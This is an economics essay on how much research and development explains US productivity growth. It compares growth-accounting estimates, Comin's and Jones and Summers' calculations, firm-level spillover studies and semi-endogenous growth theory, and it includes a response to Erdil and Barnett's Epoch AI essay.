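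Leaving out foreign research, by contrast, makes the sum smaller. American firms use discoveries from German, Japanese and Chinese laboratories, but the sum includes only research that American firms and governments pay for. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) traces gains in 69 other economies to American public research, which suggests that the benefits of foreign research can be large. Any US gains from foreign research remain in the unexplained part of TFP, where the accounts cannot separate them from the effects of better management or economies of scale.

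## How can research pay so well and still explain so little growth?

Private research yields about 55% a year to the American economy as a whole, yet it contributes only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.0% annual growth in labour productivity. Both figures can be right because the return applies only to the yearly increase in the research stock. In 2019 that increase was about 0.5% of output, so a 55% return added just under 0.3 points to growth.

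Public research is a more extreme case, with a higher return on a much smaller addition to the stock of research. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) compares the 55% return with its own estimate of 140 to 210% for nondefence public research. It also estimates that public research adds 0.19 percentage points a year to growth. Together, the two estimates imply that the public research stock grows by only about 0.1% of output annually.

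The stock of research grows by less than research spending, because some of the spending only makes up for the value that old research has lost. Suppose a country spends 3% of its output on research, and two thirds of that makes up for lost value. The stock then rises by 1% of output, and a 60% return on that increase adds 0.6 percentage points to growth. Multiplying the return by the whole 3% would give 1.8 points, three times the correct figure.

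Many older studies compared productivity growth directly with research spending as a share of output, which assumes that old research never loses its value and needs no replacement. They found total returns of 70 to 100%. Nondefence research averaged 1.6% of American output after the war, so returns that high would add 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points to growth each year, enough to account for all TFP growth.

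### What firms are willing to spend

The economist Diego Comin suspected that those returns were too high. A well-managed firm may do more research than its competitors and also become more productive for reasons unrelated to research. If a study doesn't account for management, its estimate of the return to research will include the gains from good management. His 2004 paper, *R&D*, therefore estimated research's contribution to growth without measuring its return.

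Comin's 2003 draft starts from what economists call free entry. If inventing were more profitable than other businesses, more firms would take it up until the extra profit disappeared. What firms spend on research should then equal the market value of what they invent. The draft rounds American research spending up to 2% of output, so each year's inventions must be worth 2% of output.

Comin estimates how much new technology this spending buys by valuing the technology that already exists. In his model, an invention is a new kind of capital good, such as a machine, which its owner sells for 20% more than it costs to make. A third of output goes to capital goods and a sixth of that is profit, so inventors together earn about 5.6% of output a year. With an interest rate of 7% and output growth of 3.4%, the whole stock of inventions is worth roughly one year's output. Spending 2% of output on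 research therefore adds about 2% to the stock. Comin tentatively assumes that 1% more technology raises output by 0.1% (an elasticity of 0.1), so research contributes 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

Inventions may be worth much more to their users than to their owners. Comin limits these spillovers by assuming that a firm can benefit from an invention only by buying a good that contains it. A more useful good attracts more demand, which makes the invention more valuable to its owner. But free entry fixes the total value of new inventions at 2% of output, so if each is worth twice as much, firms must have produced about half as many. Bigger spillovers per invention therefore hardly change total spillovers.

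Comin tried other markups, interest rates and research shares. He also allowed for delays, for competitors who copy inventions, and for new products that make whole groups of older ones obsolete. The contribution of research stayed below 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, while American productivity grew by 2.2% a year.

The top of that range is close to the 0.48 points in the corrected sum from official statistics, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because Comin's research share includes government-funded work. Free entry assumes that investment continues until the last project just earns back its cost, and Congress doesn't fund projects such as telescopes on that basis. We therefore can't use free entry to estimate the value of public research.

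Embodiment matters even more to the result. A hospital that reads a published trial and stops using a worthless treatment gains from research without buying anything. Comin acknowledges that if firms can benefit this way, one can make research's contribution as large as one likes by assuming a large enough spillover. He rejects this because official statistics define R&D largely as work on new products and processes, and he thinks firms have to buy those to benefit. That is plausible for a new machine tool but much less so for a discovery in a university laboratory.

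### Starting from growth itself

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid having to trace spillovers by starting with the growth of the whole economy. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. The country saves a year's research spending, but it reaches every later level of productivity a year late. If research drives all growth, the benefit of each dollar of research is:

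benefit per dollar = (g ÷ d) ÷ x

Here g is the growth rate of income per person, x is research spending as a share of income, and d is the discount rate, which is how much less people value income for each year they must wait for it. For the United States, Jones and Summers use 1.8% for g, 2.7% for x and 5% for d. Out of every $100,000 of income, the pause saves $2,700 once and costs $1,800 a year forever. Losing $1,800 a year forever is equivalent to losing $36,000 today ($1,800 ÷ 0.05), so each dollar of research brings $13.30 in benefits. The annual return is g divided by x, or 67%.

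Jones and Summers argue that society can keep the gain from research forever, even after the research stops earning income for its owner. If a program makes workers 5% more productive and a better program later replaces it, the replacement starts from that higher level of productivity.

They consider two reasons why $13.30 might be too high. First, research takes time to pay off. They assume a delay of three years for development, six for applied research and 20 for basic research, which averages 6.5 years when weighted by spending. Second, new technology may be useless until firms buy equipment that contains it, in which case the cost of that equipment should be counted too. The table applies each correction separately.

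| Jones and Summers's calculation | Benefit per dollar | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | $13.3 | 67% |
| Benefits arrive after 6.5 years | $9.6 | 20% |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 | 11% |
| A third of growth credited to capital | $8.9 | 44% |
| Net private investment added to costs | $5.3 | 27% |
| All capital deepening added to costs | $4.0 | 20% |

Research surveys also miss some of what innovation costs. Adding all venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, raises costs from 2.7% to 3.0% of GDP and lowers the benefit to about $12. In a European survey of 28 countries, firms said R&D made up only 55% of their innovation costs, which would lower the benefit to $7.30. Most of the other 45% was equipment and software, so this correction overlaps with the correction for capital investment.

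Jones and Summers conclude that it is hard to get an estimate below $4 of benefit per dollar spent, and that counting longer lives, benefits abroad or quality improvements that price indexes miss could raise the estimate above $20. But if half of productivity growth came from workers finding better methods at no cost, the $4 in the last row of the table would fall to $2. They mention this possibility and leave readers to choose the share.

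### The same unexplained growth, counted differently

The two approaches differ mainly in the share of growth they attribute to research. Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that Jones and Summers basically assume research drives all growth. They calculated their 67% return by dividing the 1.8% growth rate by the 2.7% of income spent on research, so the return can't be evidence that research explains growth. Comin instead calculates research's contribution from spending and attributes the rest of growth to management, organisation and other sources.

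Comin had the same disagreement with the economist Charles Jones, who used essentially the same model in 2001 and credited research with most TFP growth. Jones used TFP to measure technology when he estimated how research effort produces it, so improvements in management could count as results of research. His estimate relied on research employment and TFP moving together in the long run. Comin tested for this in the same data and could not confirm it.

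Putting other growth contributions into the formula shows how much depends on the assumption.

| Growth credited to research, points a year | Benefit per dollar, no delay | Benefit per dollar, 6.5-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (all growth in income per person) | $13.3 | $9.6 |
| 0.5 (top of Comin's range) | $3.7 | $2.7 |
| 0.3 (bottom of the range) | $2.2 | $1.6 |

Even if research contributes only 0.3 points of growth, it returns more than it costs. Research can therefore explain a small share of growth and still have a good return, though not the enormous return that Jones and Summers start from.

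### One more dollar of research

All these figures are averages over existing research. A government deciding whether to spend another $1 billion needs to know the marginal return, which is the return on additional research. It may be lower than the average, because new teams may pursue the same discoveries as existing ones.

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) measures how other firms are affected when one firm does more research. A maker of hospital scanners and a maker of airport scanners may use similar technology but sell to different customers, so each can learn from the other's research without losing sales. Two firms that both sell hospital scanners may instead take customers from each other, which is a gain for one firm but not for the economy. The paper uses patents to measure how similar firms' technologies are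 and sales to measure how directly the firms compete.

They also had to address Comin's concern that something else might raise both research and productivity. They used changes in federal and state tax credits, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others, regardless of the firms' prospects. They found that when a firm did more research, firms working on similar technologies gained more than its competitors lost, and the total return was at least twice the private return.

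*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extends the data, which had ended in 2001, to 2015 and expands the sample from 705 firms to 1,985. It estimates the marginal return to R&D at 58% for society and 14% for the firm that pays for it. This is good evidence that private research has large spillovers, but it doesn't show that research drives all growth, since a 58% return on a small net investment still adds little. The method also misses discoveries that help every firm equally, because it controls for productivity changes shared by all firms in a given year.

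Jones and Summers calculate the marginal benefit from a growth model:

marginal benefit = average benefit × σ ÷ (1 + (σ − θ) × g ÷ d)

In this formula, σ is the percentage increase in a year's innovation from 1% more research effort that year, and θ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier to find. With σ at 0.45 and θ at 0.5, the extra dollar brings $6.10 instead of $13.30. It brings between $3.70 and $11.40 over the range of values they try. At the bottom of that range, doubling research raises the year's innovation by only 17%.

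These marginal figures again rest on the assumption that all growth comes from research. Comin attributes much less growth to research and calculates that the United States may already spend about the right amount on it. But the 58% return on additional private research in the firm-level data suggests that the country spends too little.

### A large, sudden rise in research

The two approaches differ most in what they predict if research effort rose tenfold. In Jones and Summers's model, productivity grows 1.8% a year while research effort grows 2%, so 1% more research eventually raises productivity by 0.9%. Ten times as much research would then make the economy about eight times as productive. Comin's results imply that 1% more research raises productivity by around 0.05%, so the same tenfold increase would raise it by only about 12%.

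Jones and Summers's elasticity is probably too high even if research drives all growth. Their 2% is the growth rate of the American labour force, but the BLS stock of private research grew by about 4% a year from 1987 to 2019. Using 4% halves the elasticity to 0.45, so a tenfold rise in research makes the economy 2.8 times as productive.

Much of the gain would take years to arrive. Ten times as much research would at first raise growth from 1.8% a year to about 5% if σ is 0.45, or to about 3% if σ is 0.23. Growth would later slow if research effort stopped rising and ideas kept getting harder to find.

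Comin's figure is probably too low, because it leaves out knowledge that people can use without buying anything. It is also unreliable when the cost of research changes suddenly, because he infers the amount of new technology from what firms spend. If each experiment became ten times cheaper and firms kept their budgets the same, his formula would show no increase in invention.

The firm studies don't show what a tenfold increase in research would do either, since tax credits change research budgets by far less. An increase that large would also require investment outside research. By Jones and Summers's broadest measure, the United States spends 6.3% of GDP on capital deepening, more than twice what it spends on research. If new technology has to be built into equipment, ten times as many inventions would raise output only as fast as firms could build and install that equipment.

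## Does growth accounting reveal causes?

Suppose a parcel depot buys a machine that reads addresses and sorts boxes, and its staff then handle twice as many parcels an hour. If renting the machine would cost nearly as much as it saves, growth accounting attributes almost all of the gain to capital deepening, because each worker now has more equipment. The extra equipment is the proximate, or direct, source of the gain. But the depot could buy the machine only because engineers had developed cameras and software that could read a smudged label.

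In its 2012 note on public research, the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that growth accounting "looks at only proximate influences on productivity growth". If technical progress makes better capital possible, growth accounting attributes the whole effect to investment. This could misattribute a lot of growth, since capital deepening accounts for 0.9 of the 2.0 percentage points by which US labour productivity grows each year. Erdil and Barnett, in their Epoch AI essay, attribute none of those 0.9 points to research.

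### Crediting technology with the investment it induces

Better technology lets each worker produce more, and firms competing for workers then bid up wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that when wages rise relative to the price of capital, firms replace labour with capital in the long run. Some of the growth in capital per hour therefore results from better technology.

Suppose a new technology raises TFP by 1%, and firms keep the same amount of capital per dollar of output. Output rises by 1%, so firms add 1% to their capital. Capital receives about 36% of income, so the extra capital raises output by another 0.36%. Firms then add capital again to match, which raises output by a further 0.13%, and so on. In total, output rises by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 1.56%. The usual method counts 1% as TFP growth and 0.56% as capital deepening, although firms would have added none of this capital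 without the new technology.

To credit technology with the investment it induces, economists can compare capital with output instead of with hours worked. Hall and Jones (1999), in *Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output Per Worker*, take this approach, following Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare and other economists. The derivation starts from the usual equation, where s is capital's share of income:

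growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + s × growth of capital per hour + (1 − s) × growth of labour composition

Capital per hour equals capital per unit of output (the capital-output ratio) times output per hour, so:

growth of capital per hour = growth of capital-output ratio + growth of labour productivity

Substituting this into the first equation puts labour productivity on both sides. Collecting it on the left and dividing by 1 − s gives:

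growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP ÷ (1 − s) + (s ÷ (1 − s)) × growth of capital-output ratio + growth of labour composition

Capital now counts as a separate source of growth only when it grows faster than output, for example because households save more or a government cuts taxes on investment.

BLS doesn't publish this version, but its averages for 1987–2025 are enough to calculate it. TFP grew 0.9% a year and labour composition 0.5%. Output per unit of capital fell 0.4% a year, so the capital-output ratio rose about 0.4% a year.

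| Private nonfarm business, points a year | Usual method | Capital-output method |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.9 | 0.9 ÷ 0.64 = 1.4 |
| Capital | 0.9 | 0.56 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Labour composition | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The sums exceed the published 2.0 because of rounding, so the 1.4 could be anything from 1.3 to 1.5. Even so, TFP's share of labour productivity growth rises from a little under half to about 70%, while capital's falls from a little under half to about 10%.

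Research's contribution rises in the same proportion. Dividing the 0.38 points it adds to TFP growth by 0.64 gives about 0.6 points, or 30% of labour productivity growth. The figure for private spillovers is rounded, and that rounding alone means the share could be anywhere from 26% to 34%. Firms' returns on their own research add another 0.1 points, which brings the total to about 0.7 points, or 35%, compared with 24% under the usual method.

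This correction raises research's contribution only relative to capital's. Better management and economies of scale also raise TFP and induce investment, so their contributions grow by the same factor. Research still accounts for about 42% of TFP growth.

The method also assumes that whenever capital keeps pace with output, it does so because productivity rose. Hall and Jones justify this by arguing that a country that invests a constant fraction of its output ends up with a constant capital-output ratio in the long run. The assumption is reasonable for an average over nearly four decades, but not for two or three years, when firms may be finishing factories they planned long before.

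### Better machines that count as more machines

Better technology can also raise measured capital. Statisticians adjust for quality, so a computer that does twice as much work can count as roughly twice as much capital. BLS's measure of computer capital in private nonfarm business grew 14.3% a year from 1987 to 2024, or about 140-fold in total. The number of computers grew less than that, because much of the increase came from better machines and the rapid fall in the price of computing power. The stock of buildings and other structures grew only 1.7-fold over the same period.

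Information processing equipment, the category that includes computers, contributed 0.3 of the 0.9 points from capital deepening over this period. It contributed 0.5 points in 1990–2000, when computer capital grew 28.6% a year, and 0.2 points in 2007–19, when that growth had slowed to 5.8%. A firm's computer purchases count as investment in these figures, even if the firm bought the computers because chip design had advanced.

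Economists call technology embodied when a firm has to buy new capital goods to use it. In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997) separate embodied progress from progress that makes all inputs more productive, including old machines. They conclude that embodied progress accounts for most American growth since the war. In *How much of economic growth is fueled by investment-specific technological progress?*, Gort, Greenwood and Rupert (1999) include buildings as well as equipment, and attribute more than half of growth to technological advance in the two combined. Progress is less obvious in buildings than in computers, but they point out that the first skyscraper, finished in Chicago in 1885, had 10 storeys, and the Sears Tower, finished there in 1974, had 110. Builders needed better engineering and new materials to go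 that high.

Estimates of embodied progress rely heavily on prices. If equipment gets cheaper relative to other goods, its makers have probably become better at producing it. Gourio and Rognlie (2020), in *Capital Heterogeneity and Investment Prices*, find that a few categories, most notably computers, account for most of the fall in investment prices, while prices in most other categories have changed little. The overall estimate therefore depends on how economists weight the categories. Firms replace computers every few years, so computers make up a larger share of annual investment than of the capital stock. Weighting by annual investment thus gives a faster average fall in prices than weighting by the capital stock.

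Economists also disagree about whether ordinary growth accounting misses embodied progress. In *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting*, Oulton (2004) argues that the model used by Greenwood and colleagues is a special case of the standard method, and that their measure is closely related to TFP growth. If computer makers raise their TFP faster than other firms, competition forces them to cut their prices relative to other firms' prices, so the falling price and the computer makers' TFP growth measure the same progress. In *Growth accounting with investment-specific technological progress*, Greenwood and Krusell (2007) respond that the two approaches give very different estimates of how much embodied technology contributes to growth.

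Oulton's point is a good reason not to add an estimate of embodied progress to the 1.4 points from TFP, because that would count some progress twice. It might be fair to add the 0.2 points from the rising capital-output ratio, since cheaper computers may have led firms to acquire more capital per dollar of output. TFP and cheaper equipment would then account for at most 1.6 of the 2.0 points. Research would not explain all of that, since manufacturers also cut costs through experience on the production line.

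Embodied technology can also distort the timing of measured growth. The economists Hornstein and Krusell point out that firms don't get the full benefit of new equipment until people learn to use it. When technology improves faster, more of the equipment in use is unfamiliar, so measured productivity growth can slow for a time. Statisticians may also miss more of the quality improvement when products change quickly. Weak TFP growth over a decade therefore doesn't prove that invention was weak.

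### What would have happened without research?

A natural way to find out how much research matters is to imagine growth without it. The 35% share corresponds to a fairly mild version of this test, in which the country does only enough research to replace knowledge that loses its value. Labour productivity would then have grown by about 1.3% a year since 1987 instead of 2.0%. An hour of work in 2024 would have produced about 61% more than in 1987, instead of about 108% more.

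The same test for capital holds equipment and buildings per hour of work at their 1987 level. Without the 0.9 points a year that capital deepening contributed, output per hour would have grown 1.1% a year and been only about 50% higher by 2024. Holding capital per hour fixed would therefore have cut American growth over this period more than holding the stock of research fixed, even with research credited for the investment it induced.

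Stopping all investment would also do damage sooner than stopping all research. If capital wears out at 6% a year, as Hall and Jones assume, half of it is gone after 11 years. With a capital share of 0.36, output would then be at least 22% lower than otherwise. Stopping all research would change little at first, because firms would still be bringing earlier discoveries into use. Jones and Summers put the average delay at 6.5 years. Even if research drives all growth in income per person, as they assume, 11 years without it would leave income only about 8% lower than otherwise.

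Over several decades, investment can add only so much to growth, while technology has no such limit. An economy's long-run growth rate does not depend on how much it invests, according to an appendix on China's growth prospects by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2023). Each additional machine adds less to output than the one before, but every machine eventually needs replacing. As the stock of machines grows, replacement takes up more of the country's investment, until capital grows no faster than output.

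If a country doubled the fraction of output it invests, its capital-output ratio would eventually double. With a capital share of 0.36, output per worker would end up about 48% higher (2 to the power 0.56), roughly the gain from 20 years of growth at 2% a year. Without better technology, growth in output per worker would then stop unless the country doubled its investment rate again, which it could do only a few times before it had nothing left to consume.

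The Soviet Union shows how little heavy investment can achieve when productivity is low. In Hall and Jones's figures for 1988, its capital-output ratio would have put output per worker 23% above the American level if schooling and productivity had been the same in both countries. Soviet output per worker was only 42% of the American level. Workers had less education, and measured productivity was less than half that of the United States. Soviet research can't explain the whole productivity gap, because the measure also includes the effects of central planning.

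Lasting growth in output per worker needs continual improvement in technology or efficiency, but some of that improvement could come from people outside research. The long-run effect of stopping research is hard to estimate because the sources of growth depend on each other. Manufacturers could have spent decades learning to make better vacuum tubes without ever producing a laptop, which needed the transistor. Growth accounting gives learning and research separate shares, but it doesn't measure how much there would have been to learn if research had stopped. The estimated loss of 0.7 percentage points a year is probably too low over several decades, because other sources of productivity growth would eventually run short of new technology.

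### Research has causes too

Research and investment each partly cause the other. Scientists need instruments and laboratories, companies need trained people, and an invention needs customers who can afford it. As the economy grows, all of these become easier to supply, and a larger market gives firms more reason to pay for research.

The argument for crediting technology with the investment it induces therefore also applies to research. BLS's stock of private research grew by about 4% a year from 1987 to 2019, while output grew by about 2.9%, so roughly 70% of the growth in research only kept pace with the economy. If capital that keeps pace with output is a response to technology, research that keeps pace with output could equally be a response to whatever made the economy larger. Only about 30% of private research's contribution would then count as a separate source of growth. That share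 is too low, since some of the growth that research responded to came from earlier research, but crediting new ideas with everything that follows from them is just as one-sided.

No division of the credit can fully solve this problem. The parcel depot's gain depended on both someone inventing the sorting machine and depots being able to pay for it. Removing either would eliminate the whole gain, so each could be credited with 100% of it. Growth accounting produces shares that add up by valuing each input at its price, but those shares don't measure how much the depot would lose without the invention.

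In 1988 an American worker produced about 35 times as much as a worker in Niger. Hall and Jones attribute a factor of 1.5 to capital relative to output, 3.1 to schooling and 7.7 to productivity, which multiply to roughly 35. They then trace all three differences to a common cause, "social infrastructure", the institutions and policies that determine whether people can keep what they produce. Where officials extort money or courts don't enforce contracts, people have less reason to buy machines, study or invent.

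Social infrastructure and output per worker are closely related across the 127 countries that Hall and Jones study. Since rich countries can also afford better courts, Hall and Jones use geography and language to isolate differences in institutions that do not result from current income. They find that the difference in social infrastructure between Niger and the United States is more than enough to explain the 35-fold gap in output per worker. The estimate may be too high, because their geographical and linguistic measures reflect the influence of western Europe, which could have affected schooling and trade directly as well as through institutions.

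Good institutions may therefore cause some of the growth that the accounts attribute to capital and research. But they explain why the United States is richer than Niger better than they explain why American productivity keeps rising. A reliable court system can give firms a reason to invest and invent every year, but if the courts stay the same, something else has to improve for output per worker to keep growing.

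## Do new ideas drive growth in the long run?

In semi-endogenous growth theory, long-run growth comes from adding to the stock of ideas, meaning designs, recipes, methods and programs. People have to search for new ideas, which get harder to find, so lasting growth needs ever more research effort. The theory is the best argument against giving research a small role in growth. If it is right, income per person would eventually stop rising without new ideas, however little of past growth is attributed to research in growth accounting.

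### Why ideas differ from machines

If a firm buys a laptop for one worker, only that worker becomes more productive, and equipping a million workers takes a million laptops. A programmer has to write a spreadsheet program only once, and then a million people can use it at the same time. Economists call the laptop rival, because one person's use prevents another's, and the program nonrival. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, derives the whole theory from this difference. (This is Charles Jones, the co-author of Hall and Jones, and not the Jones of Jones and Summers.)

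Suppose a company wants to make twice as many aspirin tablets. It can build an identical second factory with the same machines and the same number of workers, and output should double. It doesn't have to discover aspirin again. If it also finds a better way to make the tablets, output will more than double. Production therefore has constant returns to rival inputs, but increasing returns to rival inputs and ideas together. In the simplest version of the model:

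Y = A^σ × L

Y is output, L is the number of workers making goods, A is the stock of ideas, and σ is the percentage increase in output from 1% more ideas. Dividing by L shows that output per worker depends on the total stock of ideas. For capital, the amount per worker matters instead. If the population doubles and the number of machines stays the same, each worker has half as many machines but just as many ideas to use.

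Paul Romer made nonrivalry the basis of a growth model in 1990 and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2018. In his model, a constant number of researchers raises technology by a constant percentage each year, so a country that permanently doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate. But the number of researchers had been rising for decades, and growth had not risen with it. To fix this, Charles Jones changed the model in 1995 so that each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last.

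### From research effort to growth

The idea production function describes how research turns into better technology:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only 41%, because some of them work on the same discoveries. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, as in Romer's model, ideas never get harder to find. If β is 3, the same researchers achieve only an eighth of their former growth rate once technology has doubled.

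For technology to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant. More research raises it by λ × growth of R each year, and better technology lowers it by β × growth of A. The two cancel when:

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of R

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ ÷ β. A 1% rise in research effort eventually raises technology by r%. If r is a third, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

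A one-time increase in research raises growth only temporarily. Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year when the world doubles its number of researchers, and λ is 1. Growth jumps to 2%, then slowly falls back as ideas get harder to find. With β at 3, Jones calculates that half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years. Technology ends up 26% better (2 to the power 1/3 is about 1.26) than it would have been, but its growth returns to 1% a year. With β at 0.2, half of the extra growth is gone after 203 years.

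Research effort can grow faster than the population only while the share of people who are researchers is rising. That share can't exceed 100%, so in the long run research effort grows no faster than the population, and neither does income per person unless returns to scale are very large. This applies to the countries that share ideas as a group. Luxembourg doesn't depend on ideas invented there, and Jones doesn't expect Kenya's growth to follow its own population.

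### Jones's account of American growth

Jones used the model in 2002 to explain American growth from 1953 to 1993, and in 2014 he and John Fernald extended the calculation to 2007. In 2022 he made a rough calculation for the period since 1950, when GDP per person grew by about 2% a year.

| Source of growth in US GDP per person since 1950 | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0 |
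| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of workers and other inputs | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, a little under one year per decade. If each year of school makes a worker 5 to 7% more productive, the extra schooling added about 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. The share of people in work rose from around 55% to 62%, mostly because more women took jobs.

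Subtracting these two sources leaves 1.3 points of TFP growth. Jones measures TFP so that it includes the investment that higher TFP induces, and his 1.3 is close to the 1.4 that the capital-output method gives for American business since 1987. He then subtracts 0.3 points for better allocation, based mainly on an estimate of how much the economy gained from less discrimination against women and Black Americans in the job market. He stresses that the 0.3 figure is very uncertain, and he left it out of his two earlier calculations.

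Jones attributes the remaining 1.0 point, half of all growth, to ideas. Estimates based on research spending statistics are about 0.6 to 0.7 points when they also credit research with the investment it induces. The two figures cover different periods and slightly different measures of growth, but they differ mostly because of method. Jones credits research with everything he can't assign to another source, so his figure for ideas includes any gains from better management or learning by doing.

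Jones's split of that point between population and research intensity is even weaker. He assumes that r is a third and that the labour force grows 1% a year, so population growth contributes 0.33 points. Research intensity, the share of people in research, must then have grown 2% a year to supply the other 0.67. If r were a half, each would contribute 0.5 points. He acknowledges that the data can't determine both r and the growth of research intensity, partly because it is unclear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research to include.

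The table shows why Jones regards much of past growth as transitional. Young Americans' schooling has levelled off since the 1990s, with about 85% finishing high school and a third finishing a four-year college. The share of people in work and the share in research both have upper limits, and once every worker is in the right job, moving them brings no further gain. Only population growth could continue forever, and it contributed 0.3 of the 2.0 points.

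Under Jones's assumptions, if the research share stopped rising, technology growth would fall gradually from 1% a year towards 0.33%. With β at 3, his formula implies that it would take about 29 years to get halfway. He also sees developments that could keep growth up, including more talented people in China and India getting the chance to do research, and AI doing research itself.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

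The theory depends on β being greater than zero. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by comparing how fast a technology improved with how much research went into it. If β were zero, growth would rise with research effort. In the United States as a whole, research effort has risen steeply since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed flat or fallen.

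Whole-economy figures can't show whether ideas are getting harder to find, because a larger economy also makes more kinds of product. In the late 1990s, several economists built models in which the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. If there are ten times as many researchers, they work on ten times as many products, so each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. In these models, ideas need not be getting harder to find in any one field, and growth can continue without a constant increase in research per product.

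Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single technologies. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, 35% a year, stayed roughly constant from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had at the start. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, in deaths from cancer and heart disease, and in data on individual companies.

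When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 45 years, or around 6.5% a year. The technology grew 35% a year, so r is 35 ÷ 6.5, or a little over 5. If λ is 1, β is then about 0.2.

| What improved | β, if λ is 1 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| TFP, whole US economy | 3 | 0.33 |
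| Corn and soybean yields | 6 to 7 | about 0.15 |

The economy-wide r of about 0.3 is therefore an average over fields that differ enormously, partly because the rows measure different things. Twice as many transistors don't make a computer twice as useful, and computers are only part of what an economy produces, so an r of 5 for chips doesn't mean that chip research raises output 15 times as much as other research. How far AI could speed up its own development depends heavily on whether the r for AI software is closer to that of chips or of corn.

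Jones points out that these results are hard to reconcile with the models in which only the number of products grows. The cases aren't a random sample, since people tend to collect long records for important technologies, but the company data support the same conclusion.

"Harder" here means that the same percentage improvement takes more research effort. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the Washington think tank's website, questions that benchmark. The objection is reasonable for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2010 multiplies the number of transistors per chip by about 700,000. Research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding roughly 40,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971, and it seems odd to call that a fall in productivity. The objection is much weaker for the economy as a whole, where β is estimated at about 3, because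 even improvements of a fixed absolute size get harder to achieve when β is above 1.

### Erdil and Barnett's reply

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett object that the economy-wide estimate assumes research causes all TFP growth. They add that even under that assumption, research has only about the same elasticity as capital, and half that of labour.

They are right about the assumption. The economy-wide r is TFP growth divided by the growth of research effort, so any TFP growth that came from sources other than research makes r too high. According to the official statistics and the estimates for public research, measured R&D accounts for about 42% of TFP growth. Multiplying the economy-wide r of 0.33 by 0.42 gives 0.14, close to the elasticity of 0.12 that Erdil and Barnett prefer.

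An undercount of research can push r the other way, but only if the uncounted research has grown at a different rate from the counted research. Suppose counted research effort grew 3% a year, but all effort, including that of people the surveys miss, grew only 2%. Then r would be 0.5 instead of 0.33. If both grew 3% a year, r would be the same however much research the surveys missed.

Erdil and Barnett's objection does not overturn the finding that ideas are getting harder to find. If management and learning by doing produced some of the growth in TFP, researchers achieved even less than Bloom and colleagues credit them with. β could still be zero only if those other sources shrank over the decades by just enough to offset a very large increase in the contribution of research. The objection is also weaker for chips, since it is hard to think of anything except research and engineering that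 could have put more transistors on them.

In percentage terms, the comparison with labour is fair, and may even overstate the effect of research. In Jones's accounting, technology multiplies labour, so 1% better technology has the same effect as 1% more workers. If r is a third, 1% more research therefore raises output a third as much as 1% more labour, not half as much. Research labour still raises output more per dollar, and using an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.12 increases that advantage from about four times to ten.

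Comparing the two elasticities is also a problem because better ideas can explain why income per person rises, whereas more labour cannot. If a country doubles its workers and its machines, it produces twice as much but has twice as many people to share it, so income per person stays the same. An AI worker, however, adds to output without being another person who needs a share of it. Erdil and Barnett can therefore reasonably expect large gains from automating ordinary work, but those gains would come from a source that earlier growth in income per person did not have, so the historical shares are not much of a guide to them.

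Erdil and Barnett's forecast also depends on ideas. The accelerating growth they expect depends on increasing returns, which in Jones's theory come from ideas. They expect most of those ideas to come from outside formal R&D.

### Whose ideas?

Ideas from outside the laboratory can be nonrival too. If a warehouse supervisor finds a quicker way to pack a lorry, every warehouse can copy it, just as every drug company can eventually copy a drug.

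Theories that leave out research departments can make the same long-run prediction. In economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, productivity rises because firms learn from producing. Jones notes that this model also has increasing returns, and that its growth also depends on population growth. More people produce more goods, and so gain more experience that everyone can use. Evidence that ideas drive growth, or that larger populations generate more of them, therefore can't show whether the ideas came from researchers or from everyone else.

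Jones counts more as research than the surveys do. He thinks the effort of starting a new company arguably belongs, and he points out that most measured R&D takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers. On a definition this broad, saying that research drives growth is close to saying that people who look for better ways of doing things drive growth, which Erdil and Barnett would have little reason to deny.

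The studies of federal science budgets and research tax credits give better evidence on counted research because they separate changes in that research from other sources of growth. Both kinds of study find that counted research raises productivity, but neither finds an effect large enough to explain most TFP growth.

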